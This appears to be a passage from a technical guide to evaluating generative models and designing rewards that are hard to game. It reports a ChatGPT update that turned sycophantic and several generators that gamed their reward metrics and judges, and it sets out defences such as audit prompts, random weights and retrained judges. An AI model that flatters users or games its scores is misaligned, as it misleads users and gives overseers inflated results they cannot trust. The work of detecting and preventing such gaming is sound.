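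OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

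Before release, the model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague warning, and later called that decision wrong.

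The user trial was a weak check because, like the new reward, it depended on whether people liked the answers at the time, so it was prone to miss much the same faults. An independent check would have tested, for example, whether the model still disagreed when a user was wrong, or whether its assessment of a plan changed when the user claimed to have written it. The expert testers were more independent, although they could not say exactly what was wrong.

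### Reaching a verdict

Developers can turn these lessons into a procedure that begins before training.

1. Start from the list of qualities that matter, and choose a final evaluator for each one that can be measured. At least one should differ from the training metrics in its data, its method and the information it uses. Write down how large an improvement counts as success and how large a loss would block release. If developers instead look at five unrelated evaluators afterwards and report whichever shows a gain, they have a 23% chance of finding a "significant" one at the 5% level when nothing has improved.

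2. Test the evaluators on outputs with known faults, including those that the reward might encourage. A translation evaluator should recognise fluent text in the wrong language, and a crystal benchmark should reject a repacked pure element. If an evaluator misses the fault, add a separate check for it.

3. Keep the final evaluators out of training, output selection and the choice of checkpoint, and replace any evaluator whose results have guided a change to the generator.

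4. Compare the finished generator with the original at matched cost. This means letting the original produce as many candidates as training consumed and selecting among them by the full training reward. A second comparison should give both generators the same budget per output, because that is what users will pay for. Use the same prompts, and hide from human judges which generator produced which output.

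5. Report every quality separately, with its margin of error and the change from the original. Show the worst results as well as the average, such as the language pair or group of speakers that lost most. If the evaluators disagree, have people examine the outputs that cause the disagreement before anyone averages the scores.

6. State which qualities, users and conditions the evaluation did not cover. An unmeasured quality should appear in the report as unknown, not as unchanged.

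For a voice anonymiser trained on privacy and word accuracy, the plan might look like this:

| Quality | Measure used in training | Final evaluator | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A small speaker verifier | Several stronger verifiers, retrained on the anonymised speech | Attackers with better methods |
| Words | One speech-to-text system | People who transcribe the recordings | Accuracy on noisy phone lines |
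| Naturalness | None | Listeners who compare the versions without labels | Comfort over long recordings |
| Emotion | None | Listeners who name the speaker's emotion | Emotions missing from the test |
| Distinct voices | None | None | Whether listeners can follow a meeting |

If the anonymiser meets its targets in the first four rows, the developers can recommend it for recordings of one speaker in conditions like those of the test, but they have no basis for recommending it for meetings.

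## Designing and revising the evaluation so that it is harder to game

Developers usually train and score a generator repeatedly, changing something each time, and competitions repeat this cycle every year or two. With each round, developers learn a little more about where the score differs from real quality. A score that was a fair guide in the first round may therefore be a poor one by the fifth, unless its designers have planned how to change it.

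### Adding the missing metric

When an evaluation leaves out a dimension, the obvious remedy is to measure it. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) tried this with image generators in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They first rewarded a generator only for its score on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture matches the prompt in details such as the number and colour of objects. The generator often drew the right objects in simplified scenes with no background. When they added HPS, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, to the reward, the generator still drew the right objects but in richer scenes.

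The second reward delayed the gaming and made it milder, but shortcuts could still take over if training went on long enough, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping training early. A KL penalty helped less. It slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar faults at similar rewards.

The evidence for the second reward is a set of example images, not a count of faults. Some of the improvement may also come from weaker pressure on GenEval. The researchers' main comparison used three equally weighted rewards, the third being CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. After 300 iterations, each score was lower than after 300 iterations of optimising for that reward alone.

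| Generator | Rewards used in training | CLIP | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One at a time | 0.343 | 0.391 | 0.639 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All three | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 M | One at a time | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 M | All three | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

A fairer test of the second reward would compare images at equal GenEval scores. The new metric can also be gamed. Liang and colleagues observed that generators trained on human-preference models often settle into a few styles, colours and templates that those models favour.

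An extra metric can also move the loss to whatever is still unmeasured. In the recommendation example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the squares of four attributes can add up to at most 100. If optimisation stops when advertising revenue and engagement have both reached 6, 28 remains for diversity and well-being, enough for about 3.7 each. If the designer then adds a metric that holds diversity at 5, only 3 remains for well-being, which drops to 1.7. Diversity gains 1.3 but well-being loses 2.0, so total utility falls from 19.5 to 18.7.

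The loss moves this way because the designer still demands as much as before from the original metrics. Lower targets for revenue and engagement, or spare capacity in the system, would have left room for both of the other qualities. Designers need not give up on new metrics because the loss moves. Prakash and colleagues repeatedly repaired their crystal generator's reward, and the repairs were worth the trouble. After adding each metric, designers should check every quality that is still unmeasured, as well as the one the new metric protects.

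### Revising the score as the outputs change

A designer who cannot score everything at once can change what the score measures during training. Theorem 3 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a rule for this. The designer picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at present, meaning those that add the most utility for the resources they take, and sets

score = U(scored attributes, left-out attributes fixed at their present values)

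This score equals people's real utility as long as the left-out attributes do not change. By the theorem, any change an efficient optimiser makes near the starting point that raises the score also raises utility. An efficient optimiser never changes an attribute more than it needs to, so it lowers a left-out attribute only to free resources for raising a scored one. Near the starting point, this exchange raises utility because the scored attributes yield more utility for the same resources.

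Sensitivities change as the outputs do, so the guarantee eventually stops holding. Proposition 4 turns the theorem into a procedure for updating the score repeatedly. If the state changes at a speed below ε and the designer updates the score after every interval δ, the state moves less than εδ between updates. As long as the theorem holds throughout that distance, every round brings an improvement. Faster optimisation therefore requires more frequent updates.

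The loss in utility grows quickly when updates are late. In the recommendation example, the two scored attributes start at 1 and should stop at 5. If they rise by 1 each round, a designer who intervenes on time gets a utility of 20. Intervening one round late gives 19.5, and two rounds late gives 16, which is no better than the starting point.

The procedure can also stall before it reaches the best state. With two metrics, it is not guaranteed to improve utility once the three most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Suppose the four attributes are at 4, 4, 4 and 7.2, for a utility of 19.2. If the designer scores two of the low attributes, the optimiser may take resources from the third low one rather than the high one. Proposition 5 avoids this by scoring the most and least sensitive attributes together and holding the others constant. In this example, that would bring one 4 and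 the 7.2 to 5.8 each, and further rounds would bring all four towards 5. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an optimiser leave a large and partly unknown set of attributes unchanged.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the sensitivity of every attribute, including the unscored ones, and gives the scored ones the right weights. A designer who knew that much could score every attribute, unless some were impractical to measure for every output. The idea is probably most realistic in that case. For example, listeners cannot rate every recording in a training run, but they can rate a hundred between rounds and report that naturalness has become the most urgent problem.

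The efficiency assumption matters just as much. Proposition 3 shows that if the optimiser may be wasteful, the only way to rule out harm is to switch it off immediately.

### Giving easily gamed metrics less weight

Frequent revision can backfire if the designer just refits the weights to the latest data. People respond to the new weights, their response changes the data, and the designer refits again. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) compares the rule this process converges to with the best rule a designer could commit to in advance. The committed rule gives less weight to data that people can manipulate and is more accurate.

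A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a measurement equals a person's quality plus a distortion, and that the distortion is the weight w on the measurement multiplied by the person's ability to manipulate it. If quality and this ability are independent and both have a variance of 1, predicting quality as w times the measurement gives an error with a variance of

(1 − w)² + w⁴

Repeated refitting settles at a weight of 0.68, with an error variance of 0.32. The best fixed weight is 0.59, with an error variance of 0.29. Keeping to 0.59 takes discipline, because data collected under that weight will make 0.74 look more accurate. Once the designer adopts 0.74, people will distort the measurement more.

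*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies scores that combine several features. The most accurate rule underweights some features, to deter people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that the score is right on average. Ball also finds that the person who uses the score does better without seeing all the features behind it. Someone who saw them would be tempted to weight them more heavily, which would bring back the incentive to distort them.

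The equivalent for a generator is to reduce the weight on any component metric that can rise without real improvement, even if that metric currently predicts quality well. The weight has to fall relative to those on the other metrics. Halving every weight would change nothing, because standard GRPO divides by the spread of the total score. Lowering a metric's relative weight also reduces the reward for real gains in it, and may not be enough when the metric is very easy to improve, like the length reward in the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues.

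### Drawing the weights at random

Designers can also leave people uncertain about the weights. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not predict which part of the field the test would cover. They also use a model to identify when such uncertainty works.

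Suppose an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome. If pay is a weighted sum of the two results and the worker knows the weights, no contract, or choice of contracts, can make both types of worker put effort into both tasks.

In the random scheme, the employer commits to a coin toss between two formulas, and the worker chooses how to divide the effort without knowing the result. Apart from a fixed amount, pay is either β·x1 + k·β·x2 or β·x2 + k·β·x1, where x1 and x2 are the measured results and k is less than 1. Neglecting one task now risks a bad draw, so a worker who dislikes risk balances the effort as a form of insurance. When the worker does some of each task, the difference between the two efforts is

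ln((λ − k)/(1 − kλ)) / (r·β·(1 − k))

where r measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk. Suppose that the harder task costs 20% more, that only the task chosen by the coin toss counts (k = 0), and that β is 1. If r is 4, the worker puts 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. If r is 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. If r is below about 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task.

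The employer has to pay workers more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer has too little need for balance between the tasks.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward, which corresponds to an r of 0. Suppose a speech generator has 10 units of effort to divide between clarity and naturalness. Each point of clarity takes 1 unit, and each point of naturalness takes 1.2. The table shows the best division under three scoring rules.

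| Scoring rule | Clarity | Naturalness | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A coin toss decides which quality counts | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same coin toss, but training uses the square root of the score | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Tossing a coin to choose between two sets of weights makes no difference by itself, because the two sets average out to the known weights. Taking the square root means that a bad draw lowers the score more than a good draw raises it, which has the same effect as risk aversion. But the coin toss is then unnecessary, since a known score of √clarity + √naturalness leads to the same division between clarity and naturalness. Designers who want balance can get it more simply from a stricter combining rule, such as the geometric mean.

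Developers can save money by scoring each GRPO group on one randomly chosen metric, since each output then needs one measurement instead of several. The training signal is noisier, but its average is proportional to the signal from MO-GRPO, which standardises every metric before adding them up. The noise may also help in ways that this comparison of averages doesn't capture, as it seemed to when Yang and colleagues left out random criteria at each step.

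Randomly weighting the quality and evasion scores is better suited to competitions than to training runs, because entrants are people who may prefer a safe result to a gamble, and they often submit only a few systems.

### Hiding audits among the usual prompts

When schools are under pressure to raise test results, the results sometimes improve more than pupils' knowledge does. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, blame this on tests that repeat the same content and style from year to year. They cite a Massachusetts test-preparation book that advised pupils to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers.

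They distinguish two ways teachers inflate results. Reallocation, which is the problem of a missing metric, means spending more time on tested topics and less on others. Pupils do know the tested topics better, but their total score no longer represents their knowledge of the whole subject. Coaching, which is the problem of a wrong metric, means teaching unimportant details of the test, such as those ratios, so that even the result on a single topic is misleading.

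Koretz and Béguin propose placing audit items inside the real test. Some cover content that the test normally omits, and others ask about familiar content in an unfamiliar style. A separate audit test would have no consequences for pupils, who might not try as hard. The comparison is then

inflation = (rise on the usual items) − (rise on the audit items)

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* covers the first three trials, which used mathematics tests where earlier research had documented score inflation. In many cases the audit items worked as expected, despite strong biases towards underestimating it.

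Developers can do the same with prompts. Suppose a generator's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% on the usual prompts, but only from 58% to 65% on audit prompts. Up to 13 of the 20 points may be inflation. With 2,000 usual and 400 audit prompts, all newly written for each round, the margin of error on the 13-point estimate is about 7 points. With only 100 audit prompts, it is about 14 points, too wide to conclude anything.

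The main burden is writing new prompts of steady difficulty. If the audit prompts get harder between rounds, the formula will show inflation that has not occurred. Test designers often reuse a template to keep difficulty constant, but Koretz and Béguin warn that this repetition makes coaching possible. Audit prompts also lose their value once developers start using the audit results to choose designs.

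Developers may also want to use audits in training. People could check a random sample of outputs and penalise any that game the score. If gaming adds 0.2 to an output's score and people check 2% of outputs, a penalty above 10 means that gaming lowers the score on average.

Standard GRPO undermines this arithmetic because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose half the outputs in each group game the score and people check whole groups at random. In an unchecked group, the gaming outputs receive an advantage of +1 and the rest receive −1. In a checked group the signs reverse, but the size stays at 1 however large the penalty is. People would therefore have to check more than half of all groups to discourage gaming. Leaving out the division restores the effect of a large penalty, but the rare checks may then cause abrupt changes in the generator.

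### What to publish and what to keep secret

The argument for keeping a scoring formula secret is that people game published ones. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools responded to the rankings in *U.S. News*, which published its indicators and weights. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their average admission scores, and some created temporary jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine announced that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

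In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) use the history of computer security to argue against secrecy as the main protection. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attack harder, but they argue that relying mainly on secrecy creates false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding and reporting faults. The VoicePrivacy organisers benefited from openness when outside teams showed that their test had overestimated privacy.

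Keeping the weights secret also gives weak protection. If entrants know the five component metrics of a weighted sum and see the total for five sufficiently different systems, they can calculate the weights. A generator can be optimised against the total without access to the formula, because every reward already depends on it. Secrecy also prevents people who receive only the total from applying their own priorities or seeing which qualities the formula omits.

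Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers to stay secure even if their design was public, as long as the key, which is easy to replace, was secret. The designers of an evaluation can similarly publish the qualities it measures, the metrics, the combining rule and the known gaps, while keeping the current prompts and recordings secret. After each round, they can replace the prompts and recordings and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check them for mistakes.

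Leaks are still possible, for example through a contractor or a copy that ends up in training data. To detect one, designers can compare results on the secret prompts with results on new prompts that were equally difficult for the original generator. A much higher score on the secret set suggests that it has leaked. If someone finds a way to game the live evaluation, designers can ask them to report it privately and publish it only after there has been time to fix it, as is common in computer security.

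### Updating the evaluator against the generator

Training gradually moves a generator's outputs away from those its judge was trained on. Developers can respond by also retraining the judge on the kind of output it now has to score. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to do this: collecting new preferences in each round, asking a language model to compare the latest outputs, or having a single model act as both generator and judge.

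The generator and the judge may adapt to each other and settle on a shortcut that neither corrects. Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a method that trains one model in both roles. When the model relied only on its own rewards, it often failed to become a reliable judge, which suggests that human preferences are still necessary.

Adversarial methods make the judge oppose the generator. In APO, another method they describe, the two train in turn, with the judge learning to resist the outputs that currently exploit it. This does not require new human ratings at every step, but it can be unstable. Suppose that there is a balance between how often the generator uses a shortcut and how heavily the judge penalises it. Let x be how far the use of the shortcut is above that balance, and y how far the penalty is above it. If both are updated at once with step size η, then

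x ← x − η·y and y ← y + η·x

When the judge penalises a shortcut heavily, the generator uses it less. The judge then lowers the penalty, and the shortcut returns. Each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the swings are about 4.4 times as large after 300 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth. A related problem is that the judge stops recognising a shortcut once the generator has stopped using it. Keeping examples of old exploits in the judge's training data addresses this.

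Developers can also revise a judge by hand. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for generators that make videos of robots carrying out instructions. Two existing reward models had given some credit to all 60 test clips in which the robot failed or the outcome was not visible. The researchers built a new judge from a language model that can examine video. It describes what happens before it receives the instruction, which makes it less likely to mistake the requested action for the one in the video. They then revised the judge through 16 versions, testing them on 100 ordinary clips and 80 chosen to reveal gaming, including the 60 failed or unclear ones.

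For clips that the judge can assess, the reward is

(0.7·T + 0.2·P + 0.1·V)·(0.5 + 0.5·P)

where T is task completion, P is physical plausibility and V is visual quality. By this formula, a clear and plausible video of a robot failing its task would still earn 0.3. A gate therefore sets the reward to 0 whenever the evidence shows failure or the essential action is not visible. With the rest of the judge unchanged, the gate reduced the number of wrongly rewarded clips from 48 to 0 out of 60 when the judge used the language model Doubao 2.1 Pro, and from 51 to 3 when it used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The stricter rule did not punish real progress. Of 20 clips that showed some, the number that wrongly received 0 fell from three to none with Doubao and stayed at one with Qwen.

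Li and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the judge on these same clips, so the results do not show how well it would judge new ones. The labels were also automatic. A drop from 48 errors to none is too large to be luck, but a smaller error rate could remain. A judge that wrongly rewards 5% of failures has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 60 clips. If a team tried 16 such judges, all independent, there is about a 53% chance that at least one would make no mistakes.

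Training with the new judge improved three video generators by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points on questions about what their videos showed. The gains were measured against the generators before training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new judge.

Some systems train another component alongside the generator without updating the evaluation. Liang and colleagues trained a critic to predict, from a half-finished image, the reward the finished image would receive. Training the critic alone for 15 iterations before training the generator raised the final GenEval score from 0.542 to 0.639, so starting with an untrained critic can hold training back. But the critic learns to predict a fixed reward, including the reward's mistakes, and cannot correct them.

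A score of 0.8 from one version of a judge may not mean the same as 0.8 from the next, so developers should save outputs from each generator and score them again with each new judge. For an evasion metric, they should also keep the old recognisers and report the result from whichever recognises the most outputs, in case the new one is weaker.

### Matching the design to the failure

The right design depends on what has gone wrong with the evaluation, and some failures call for more than one.

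| Failure | Design | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dimension | Add a metric for it | Slower progress on the other metrics | The loss moves to another unmeasured quality |
| Missing dimension that is expensive to measure | Check it between rounds and revise the score | Repeated human checks and slower training | The revision comes too late |
| Missing dimension that entrants neglect | Draw the weights at random | Less predictable results | Entrants do not mind the risk |
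| Missing dimension or wrong metric that nobody has noticed | Hide audit prompts among the usual ones | New prompts for every round | Developers start to optimise for the audits |
| Wrong metric | Reduce its relative weight | Less reward for real gains | The metric is so easy to raise that a small weight is enough |
| Wrong metric | Revise or retrain the judge on known exploits | New human ratings, and old outputs to score again | The judge and the generator settle on a shared shortcut |
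| Weak recogniser | Retrain it on the latest outputs, keep the old ones and invite outside attackers | More computing and expert time | A stronger recogniser exists that nobody has tried |
| Leaked test | Replace the secret prompts each round and publish the old ones | A constant supply of new material | The new prompts closely resemble the old ones |
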